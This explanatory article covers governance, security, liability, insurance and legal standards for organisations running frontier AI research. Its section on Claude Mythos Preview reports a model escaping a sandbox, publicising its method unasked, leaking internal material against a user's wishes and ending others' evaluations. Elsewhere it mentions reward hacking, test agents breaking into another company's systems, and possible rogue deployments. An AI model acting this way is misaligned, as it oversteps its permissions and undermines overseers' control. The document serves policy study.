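# Governance and security standards for organisations that host frontier AI research

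## What a research host is and what it controls

A research host is an organisation that runs frontier AI research. It employs the researchers, owns or rents the computers, keeps the trained models and decides which experiments go ahead. A frontier model is among the most capable when it is built, so the models that qualify change every few months. The best-known hosts are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. "Research host" describes a role and has no legal force. Statutes use narrower terms. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a model using more than a set amount of computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

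Rules for these organisations are recent. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Many hosts also publish safety frameworks, which are written rules on which capabilities count as dangerous and what must be in place before work continues. The main reason to hold hosts to any standard is that much of the harm from a badly run host would fall on people who have no say in its decisions.

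### What is in the host's hands

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of learned numbers. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, without the host's filters and monitoring. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent copying. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as a reason against relying on controls built into the model.

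The host also controls the computing clusters on which it trains and runs models, so it decides how to divide that capacity between customers and its own research. Some of the internal share goes to models that the public has never seen. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Researchers there often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code, change experimental code or launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal deployment by the model's task, so a model that writes training data or maintains core infrastructure counts even if customers can use it too. This second definition is the better guide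 to risk, because releasing a model publicly does not make its access to the training pipeline any safer.

Research also produces hazardous findings. For example, a model may discover a flaw in widely used software that the software's developers do not know about. The host then decides whom to tell and when.

Finally, a host has to manage the people who use its internal systems. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions can make an internal system do harm, either on purpose or through a badly written instruction. Visitors can pose the same problem. A researcher from METR, an independent organisation that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI, spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). A visitor with that much access can test far more than an outsider can, but the host has to guard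 against misuse as it would with an employee.

### Companies, nonprofits, universities, governments and shared facilities

Companies dominate frontier research because they can pay for it on a scale that no university or charity can. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

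A host's legal duties depend partly on what it does and partly on what kind of organisation it is. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, California and New York use the same two tests: how much computing went into the model, and whether the developer and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Developers above that revenue threshold count as "large" and have heavier duties. New York exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research and Empire AI, a shared research computing consortium, but California has no such exemption. New York's definition of a "person", as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, covers only nongovernmental bodies.

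| Kind of host | What it can draw on | Position under the two state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Investors' money, sales, long computing contracts | Covered if it trains a frontier model; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Nonprofit laboratory | Donations, grants, sometimes a commercial affiliate | Same tests as a company; an affiliate's revenue counts |
| University | Researchers, students, grants; seldom a cluster of frontier size | Exempt in New York for academic research; no exemption in California |
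| Government laboratory | Public budgets, classified knowledge | Outside New York's definition of a "person"; answers mainly to its own government |
| Joint facility | A cluster that several institutions share | Empire AI exempt in New York; in California the duty falls on whoever starts the training run |

A large private university takes in well over $500 million a year, so it would count as a large developer under the wording of the California test if it trained a frontier model, while an accredited university in New York would be exempt for the same project. Joint facilities split the host's powers between one body that owns the machines and another that trains the model, and the law applies to the second. California may soon have such a facility, since the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

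The EU AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, though Kwon and Casper read this exemption as narrow. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it remains an open question whether the Act applies to a company's internal use of its own models.

Voluntary rules, like money, are concentrated in companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve safety frameworks, all from companies. For now that does little harm, since few other institutions can afford a frontier training run. But shared clusters are meant to make such runs possible for more institutions, and model weights stolen from an exempt laboratory would be just as useful to a thief.

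### One model from training to release

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, shows the order in which a host makes its decisions. Most of what follows comes from the model's *System Card* (2026), which is unusually frank but is still the company's account of its own conduct.

The host decides whether to start a training run, what to monitor and whether to continue. Anthropic, for example, saved snapshots of a model during training and kept a helpful-only version without safeguards. Early signs suggested that the model had very strong general abilities. Staff also saw some reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, but they could not tell how much this would also happen in real work.

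The next decision was whether employees could use the model. Anthropic had previously allowed internal use as soon as a snapshot passed the tests run during training. For the first time, the company kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours and let only a small group try it. Specialists in security, alignment (whether a model does what its makers intend) and interpretability (what goes on inside it) ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, which it refused to do even under pressure. They found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. Research leaders reviewed the results and lifted the block, and wide internal use began on 24 February.

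Problems then emerged that the review had missed. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off test computer, and contact the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another case, it published internal technical material against the user's wishes. When a researcher asked it to end one evaluation, it also ended similar evaluations belonging to everyone else. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions, and conceded that it had not known the level of risk when it first let staff use the model. The 24-hour review was too short, and its simulations were too different from the long working sessions in which the problems arose.

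At this stage the host must decide whether to keep using the model, restrict it or train it further. Anthropic kept using it and adjusted the training several times. There was some reason for confidence, because the sandbox was separate from the machines that held the weights and the model never showed that it could reach those machines.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, so the company gave access only to selected partners, for defensive security work. No rule required this, including the company's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the protection of people outside the company depended at that step on its leaders' judgement.

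General release came on 9 June, with a successor. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that hand queries on some topics to a weaker model. It released Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same pattern for the November versions. Release has thus become a series of choices about who gets which version, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions notes that external evaluators' findings contribute to launch decisions.

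Fifteen weeks passed between the first wide internal use of Mythos Preview and the general release of a model in its class. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers usually use models internally for weeks or months before release. A test timed for the release date gives no protection during that period. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made this argument early, comparing AI to research on dangerous pathogens and to nuclear technology, where strict security applies long before the results are used. Internal use can also do lasting damage. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the training data of its successors.

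A host's own premises are arguably the safest place to run a new model, because the users are employees and the company controls the environment. This argument had some force early in 2026, but it depends on what the models cannot yet do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* draws on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and covers the weeks in which Mythos Preview entered internal use. METR judged that internal AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against serious efforts to shut it down. It expected that limit to weaken within months.

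### Four ways a host can cause harm

- Theft of weights: someone copies the model and runs it beyond the host's control.
- Misuse: a person with access, whether a customer, an employee or an intruder, uses the model to hurt others.
- A model acting outside its permitted limits: the model does something that nobody authorised, such as entering a system closed to it.
- Failure to pass on a warning: someone at the host sees a sign of danger, and the people who could act on it do not hear of it or do not grasp it in time.

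One failure can make another worse. After a theft, the host can no longer cut off a user who does harm, so the misuse can continue indefinitely. When a warning is missed, every other problem has more time to grow. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems, engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

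### Who decides, and what keeps the model in

In a company, shareholders own the business and usually elect the directors. The directors form the board, which appoints the chief executive and has final responsibility. Executives run the host day to day and make most of the decisions that Mythos Preview required. Safety staff test models and propose limits on their use. Security staff protect the weights and networks and watch for intruders. Universities and nonprofits have no shareholders, but someone must still do each of the other jobs.

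Internal auditors and outside evaluators also check the host's work. Internal auditors are staff who test whether the host's controls function and report to the board, so that the managers they examine cannot suppress the findings. Gomez and colleagues trace internal audit to the 1930s and describe it as standard in listed companies and banks, but in late 2025 they found little evidence that anyone was checking frontier developers' governance and organisational controls in this way. Outside evaluators, such as METR and the government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, test models and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that their work complements a host's own safety processes but cannot replace them. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals their makers did not intend), wants outsiders to review training runs as well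 as finished models, because although a developer knows its own runs best, it may lack the expertise to spot scheming as it emerges.

All these people work on two problems, governance and security. Governance determines who makes decisions and who answers for them. Security keeps people out and models in, using locks, passwords, network barriers, logs and monitoring. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related distinction between technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, and institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. In the Mythos Preview review, the block that kept the model out of the coding tools was a security measure, but lifting it was a governance decision that a stronger block would not have improved.

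California's law also separates the protection of unreleased weights from internal governance. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists them as separate items among the subjects of a large developer's published framework. Gomez and colleagues expect an audit of decision rights to stay valid longer than an audit of access controls, and both to outlast a test of the model itself, which goes out of date as attackers find new methods.

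A host needs both governance and security, because a secure host can still choose to release a dangerous model, and a carefully governed one can still have its model weights stolen. Governance must also decide how much risk is acceptable, and to whom, which no technical measure can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that established standards define "risk" differently. ISO 31000, the general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A board with commercial objectives can therefore follow ISO 31000 faithfully and still leave out harm to people outside the company if that harm doesn't affect those objectives.

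## Why a host's weak risk management costs other people

Economists call a cost or benefit of a decision an externality when it falls on someone other than the person who decides. A factory that pollutes a river saves money on filters, but fishermen downstream lose their catch, and the factory's accounts don't include that loss. Fathom's *A Model Escapes. Your Business is on the Hook* recounts how OpenAI's test models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face suffered the damage, though it had no part in the decision to run the test.

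Suppose a host spends x dollars a year on precautions, which leaves a yearly chance p(x) of disaster. The chance falls as x rises. If a disaster would cost the host H and everyone else E, the host's expected yearly cost is

x + p(x) × H

and society's is

x + p(x) × (H + E).

Spending on precautions, x, is a cost to both the host and society because the engineers and equipment could have been used for something else. The host keeps adding precautions as long as one more dollar cuts its own expected loss, p(x) × H, by more than a dollar. For society, more precautions are worthwhile until one more dollar no longer cuts the total expected loss, p(x) × (H + E), by a dollar. If E is large, reaching that point takes much more spending.

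Ordinary financial caution does not close the gap. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) defines an investor's risk-adjusted value as the expected return minus a penalty for how widely returns vary, scaled by the investor's dislike of risk. Both terms describe the investor's own returns, so even a very risk-averse investor can give E no weight unless someone deliberately adds it to the calculation.

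### A worked example

A hypothetical host can do nothing extra, buy a $50m programme of precautions, or buy a $300m one. A disaster would cost the host $2bn and other people $50bn. The last three columns give the yearly cost of each option, including expected losses.

| Programme | Yearly chance of disaster | Host's own cost | Society's cost | Host's cost if liable, with $10bn of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
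| None | 4% | $80m | $2,080m | $400m |
| $50m a year | 2% | $90m | $1,090m | $250m |
| $300m a year | 0.5% | $310m | $560m | $350m |

With no programme, the host has a 4% chance each year of losing $2bn, an expected loss of $80m a year. The $50m programme halves that chance, which saves the host an expected $40m a year, less than the programme costs. The $300m programme is even worse value for the host. So the host does nothing, which is a sound financial decision from its own point of view.

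If the outsiders' $50bn loss is counted, the same $50m reduces expected losses by $1,040m a year. Moving up to the $300m programme costs another $250m and reduces them by another $780m, so the most expensive option is best for society. Compared with that programme, doing nothing leaves the host $230m a year better off and adds $1,750m a year to other people's expected losses.

The result would hold with a figure well below $50bn. The $50m programme is worth buying for anyone who could lose more than $2.5bn, because cutting the chance of a $2.5bn loss by two percentage points is worth $50m. The $300m programme becomes the best choice when the total loss exceeds about $16.7bn, so $15bn in losses to outsiders, added to the host's own loss, would be enough.

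*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone, and uses that figure as a reference point for AI-assisted bioterrorism. It estimates that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150bn. Lives and property account for only $56bn of that, and most of the rest came from fear and lost business.

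The probabilities are unreliable because nobody has a record of AI disasters from which to calculate, for example, that a risk management programme cuts the chance of one from 2% to 0.5%. Managers who prefer the cheap option can therefore usually find an estimate that supports it.

### When the host cannot pay

Making the host pay for the harm it does would not fully solve the problem, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a court could charge the host for the whole $50bn, its costs would match society's and it would buy the $300m programme. But a host with $10bn of assets treats any disaster as a $10bn loss. Its expected costs are then $400m with neither programme, $250m with the $50m programme and $350m with the $300m programme, so it buys the $50m one. The victims bear whatever its assets do not cover.

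Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a judgment in full "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In the notation above, a fully liable host whose assets A are less than the total loss minimises x + p(x) × A, however large E is. Shavell proves that a party with few enough assets takes no care, and that above that level, care rises with assets.

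He also distinguishes doing an activity carelessly from doing one that should not be done at all. An electricity company with $100m of assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it considers only the $100m it could lose. Likewise, the invented host will go ahead with any research worth more than $250m a year to it, even though the cheapest way to do that research costs society $560m.

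The legal rule makes some difference to which programme a host chooses. Under strict liability the host pays whenever it causes harm, but under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than due care. If courts treated the $300m programme as due care, a host that bought it would face only its own $2bn loss, for a yearly cost of $310m. It would prefer that programme to the $50m one once its assets passed $13bn, compared with $16.7bn under strict liability. A host with $10bn in assets would choose the $50m programme under either rule.

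Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a liability of $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Many of the start-ups plausibly could not, though Anthropic, then worth about $60bn, might have raised the money from investors. Those finances are long out of date, since *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at $965bn in June 2026. But a high valuation is poor security for victims, because it depends on investors' hopes, which a disaster would destroy. No host could pay for losses on the scale of a pandemic.

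Trout, who works for an AI insurer, concludes that hosts' inability to pay for the damage from an accident is not the main problem. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash against an accident, and thinks competition matters more. Safety research is expensive and rivals can copy the results, so each host has a reason to let another pay for it. Hosts also share a reputation, so an accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would hurt all of them, but each bears the full cost of its own precautions.

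### One host's security depends on another's

If two hosts hold equivalent weights, a thief needs to steal from only one of them. Suppose each host faces a 4% yearly chance of theft, independent of the other. The chance that both keep their weights is 0.96 × 0.96, which leaves a 7.8% chance of at least one theft. If one host cuts its own chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one theft falls only to 4.5%, almost all of it due to the other host's decision not to do the same. If both make the cut, it falls to 1.0%. With ten such hosts, that chance starts at 33.5% and falls only to 31.1% if one host makes the same improvement.

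In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) analysed how this kind of dependence affects incentives, using airline baggage as their main case. An airline that screens its own bags is still exposed to bags transferred from an airline that does not. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 began its journey in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection.

In their two-airline example, a bomb costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of a bomb from its own passengers. If the other airline does not screen, there is a further 10% chance of a bomb from that airline.

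If the other airline screens, screening is worthwhile, because it costs 185 and prevents an expected loss of 200. If the other does not, an airline that screens pays 185 and still expects to lose 100 to transferred bags, for a total of 285. Not screening has an expected cost of 280, made up of 200 from its own bags and 80 from transferred bags in the cases where its own have not already destroyed the plane. Each airline therefore does best by matching the other's choice. Both screening and neither screening are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither airline gains by changing its choice alone, but the expected cost to each is 185 if both screen and 280 if neither does. A fine of slightly more than 5 for not screening is enough to rule out the outcome in which neither screens.

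A small intervention works only within a range of screening costs. If screening cost between 200 and 280, neither airline would screen, whatever the other did, although both would be better off if both screened. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise by one airline to screen would not lead the other to screen.

Weights are more like another of Kunreuther and Heal's cases, the computer network, than like baggage. A bomb explodes once, on one plane, but one infected computer can infect all the others. In a network, the incentive to protect one's own machine shrinks towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. For two hosts at the 4% level the effect is slight, since the better programme removes 3.5 percentage points of joint risk if the other host is perfectly secure and 3.4 points if it is not. As long as only a handful of hosts hold equivalent weights, the losses that each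 host leaves out of its calculations matter more than any loss of incentive caused by other hosts' weak security.

Hosts also differ in size and cost, which the simplest model leaves out. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to parties that differ and gives conditions for "tipping", where a change by some leads the others to change too. If those conditions held among hosts, a standard that bound only the few most influential ones could be enough to shift the rest.

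### Racing

Competition adds a danger that would exist even if no outsider could be hurt. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

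A team values its own success at 1, any disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway. The teams stop trimming when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

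s = μ/(en)

and a chance of disaster of 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, where μ is the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it rises to 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, the danger disappears. A larger μ also reduces the danger.

In this model, information about capability increases the risk of disaster. With two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if each learns everyone's. This result counts against rules that make hosts publish how capable their models are. Publishing precautions, however, could help build the trust that lowers e.

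The model has one race with one winner, and safety precautions only slow competitors down. Real hosts release AI models every few months, and some precautions improve the product. Trout argues that competition pushes a host to stop its AI models from inventing facts, because customers notice, but gives it little reason to prepare for a rare catastrophe. His evidence of neglect includes rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The rushed tests are the strongest of this evidence because they show hosts cutting a precaution short to meet a schedule, whereas the survey shows only what experts want.

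### What outsiders gain, and what slowing down costs

Outsiders also benefit from frontier research, often without paying for it. Trout and colleagues take catastrophe seriously, but they also count a failure to develop advanced AI as a large loss. They report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Claude Mythos Preview to ship 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. The same ability is also dangerous. They quote the head of the US National Security Agency, who told senators that the model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours.

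These gains matter mainly for deciding whether to do the research at all. The three programmes in the worked example are ways of doing the same research, so benefits to outsiders affect the choice between them only if precautions delay or reduce those benefits. The $300m programme is better for society than the $50m one by $530m a year. With a technology this valuable, a delay could quite possibly cost outsiders more than that, which would make the $50m programme the better of the two. With Mythos Preview, though, much of the benefit came from the precaution itself, because defenders got the model first.

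Competition discourages caution. If a careful host slows down, its customers and researchers may move to a careless one, which then builds the next powerful system. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, but only if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, Bloomberg Law reported. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that by the end of November the company had delayed training its next model anyway and was asking for mandatory checks on AI.

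The racing model's assumptions allow a rough test of the worry, using two teams with full enmity and μ = 1 that both start at s = 0.5. If one team becomes more careful while the other stays where it is, the overall chance of disaster falls from 50% to 43% as the careful team moves up to s = 0.83. More caution past that point raises the chance slightly, to 44% at complete safety, where the careful team wins one race in eight.

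If the rival sees the change and believes it, its best reply to a completely safe opponent is s = 0.82, and the chance of disaster drops to 12%. Against a rival that takes no precautions and will not change, complete safety achieves nothing because the rival always wins, and the careful team does best at about s = 0.33. In this model, a careless rival can therefore be a reason to take less than maximum caution, but never to be as careless as the rival.

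### Liability and insurance

Liability influences a host's decisions only if victims can win in court, which requires showing who caused the harm. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed many months of forensic work to trace the Pan Am bomb. If criminals used weights stolen from one host that were equivalent to another's, proving whose they were could be just as hard. Courts would also struggle to make a host pay for a general loss of confidence, which made up much of the cost of the September 2001 attacks. The threat of lawsuits can also suppress useful information, because lawyers may advise a company to bury an investigation's findings. Trout and colleagues say there is evidence of this in cyber insurance.

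Several proposals address the problem that a host cannot pay damages beyond its assets. Shavell considers extending liability to shareholders or parent companies, which helps if they have money at stake and can control what the company does. Trout and colleagues describe a scheme that would make the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt host could not, giving hosts a reason to police one another. They also report a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil for larger punitive damages after near misses. A host would then pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as the harm it did, but courts could not award damages after a disaster that left nobody to sue.

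Insurance could make a host pay for its risks before anything goes wrong, but a host with few assets has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have borne. So the law would have to make cover compulsory, and the effect would then depend on what the insurer can observe about the host's risk management.

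Suppose the invented host must insure the whole $52bn. An insurer that can check which programme is in place charges 4%, 2% or 0.5% of that sum accordingly, so the host's costs equal society's. An insurer that cannot check charges everyone the same price. The host then buys no programme, which is worse than the $50m programme it would have chosen with its own $10bn at risk. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) adds that such requirements can exclude parties with few assets even when their work is worthwhile. A small nonprofit laboratory would be an obvious example.

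No insurer sells $52bn of cover, but a smaller amount can still give the host a reason to take precautions. With $20bn of cover and premiums that depend on the programme, the host's yearly costs under the three options would be $800m, $450m and $400m, so the $300m programme would be its cheapest choice. Many victims would still not be fully compensated. Limited insurance capacity is therefore a bigger obstacle to compensation than to prevention, provided the insurer can judge the host's precautions. Trout and colleagues doubt that past claims will help insurers much with this, because the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. They want insurers to test systems directly, as some cyber insurers already do.

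Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes insurers preparing to exclude AI risk from their policies. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, treats this retreat as serious enough to need government intervention. Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, and its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5bn copyright settlement.

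Nuclear power offers a model for sharing losses that are too large for one insurer. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500m of an accident, the industry collectively covers about $13bn more, and the government backs both. Nuclear operators also have a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and Trout and colleagues propose one for frontier developers. Trout's earlier article recommends compulsory cover for catastrophes only, ideally from a single specialised mutual. Kunreuther and Heal also favour a single insurer, but for a different reason. An insurer that covers both airlines gains whenever screening stops a bomb, whichever plane the bomb would have destroyed.

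A mutual insurer would still count only its members' losses, and any losses above the layer the industry covers would fall on taxpayers or victims. A government guarantee can also encourage the carelessness whose costs it is meant to cover. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy, has done this. Ziosi and colleagues exclude risk transfer from their definition of mitigation because moving a loss to someone else does not make the harm any less likely.

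### Regulation and changed control

A regulator could require the $300m programme. That would protect outsiders without waiting for a disaster or a lawsuit. A rule that binds every host also solves the airlines' problem, since each host can rely on the others to comply. But the regulator must know which programme to require, and the hosts have most of that knowledge. A rule also does little about a careless host in a country that has not adopted it.

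Shavell also points out that obeying the rules does not make a host pay for the risk it still imposes on others. Such a host pays $310m a year, including its own expected losses, but none of the $250m of expected loss that still falls on outsiders. It will therefore take on some research that is not worth its full cost. Criminal penalties can deter managers who have little to fear from their company's bankruptcy, but imprisonment also burdens society.

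Changing who owns or controls the host, for example by giving a nonprofit power over its board, is a way to change the host's aims, whereas liability, insurance and regulation change only what it costs to pursue them. Suppose the new controller counts each dollar that outsiders lose as w dollars of its own. It then treats a disaster as a loss of $2bn + w × $50bn. At w = 1% the loss is $2.5bn, and the $50m programme becomes worth buying. At about 29% the loss is $16.7bn, and the controller picks the $300m programme at that weight or any higher one. A controller that gives an outsider's dollar a third of the weight of its own would therefore make the best choice for society. This approach doesn't require anyone to prove who caused a disaster, and it doesn't depend on the host's assets.

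Changing who controls the host does not compensate the victims, however, and it cannot protect the weights that a rival holds. It also fails if the controller does not learn in time what is happening, or if the host needs money so badly that investors make the final decisions.

Good intentions can even intensify the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, e measures how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be. People who run a host for the sake of humanity may fear that outcome more than shareholders who would accept second place if it were profitable. A controller could count every outsider's loss in full, decide that the world will be safe only if its own host finishes first, and cut precautions to make that more likely.

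## The laws and pledges a host must meet

As of December 2026, none of the main rules for hosts limits the risk that a host may impose on other people. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The EU's AI Act imposes wider duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to fulfil them. Six companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no penalty for violations.

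### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with revenue above $500m.

The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1bn of property damage, excluding falls in share prices. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

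A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its protection of unreleased weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models that its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part in them.

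The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This requirement covers the period before release, but a quarterly summary can come late. Mythos Preview, for example, was in wide internal use for six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

The company decides what its framework promises, so a host can comply by promising little and keeping that promise. The attorney general can seek up to $1m per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, makes a materially false statement, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. A single $1m fine would not deter the host in the worked example, which saved at least $10m a year by skipping precautions.

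A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a host whose weights are stolen need not file an incident report with the state until someone is hurt.

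SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They may report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or a superior, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Directors and officers must see those reports at least quarterly, unless the report accuses them. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee even without the report. Other staff, such as an engineer who notices a danger while training models, must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

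### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amended text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) copies most of SB 53, including its definition of a critical safety incident, so it has the same gap on stolen weights. The act will apply from 1 January 2027 to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

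Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. This prevents a company from delaying its report until an internal investigation ends. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

The Act's maximum penalty is $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one. Before the amendments, the maximums were $10m and $30m, according to Morrison Foerster. The Act gives people who suffer harm no right to sue. The final version also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

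New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which they must renew at least every two years. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The requirement resembles a licence, but nothing in the text allows the state to refuse one, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

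New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and large developers will pay for it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. The department can add reporting requirements without a new statute, so New York's rules may tighten faster than California's.

Incident reports in both states are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders will learn little directly from them. California must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028.

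### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not prove that a company complies with the Act.

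A signatory identifies the systemic risks of a model, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must complete this process at least before putting the model on the EU market, and must run lighter tests throughout the model's life. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws on the code and SB 53, schedules those tests each time effective computing power doubles and before new teams gain access to the model. A host that followed the template would therefore have had to test Mythos Preview before its wide internal release.

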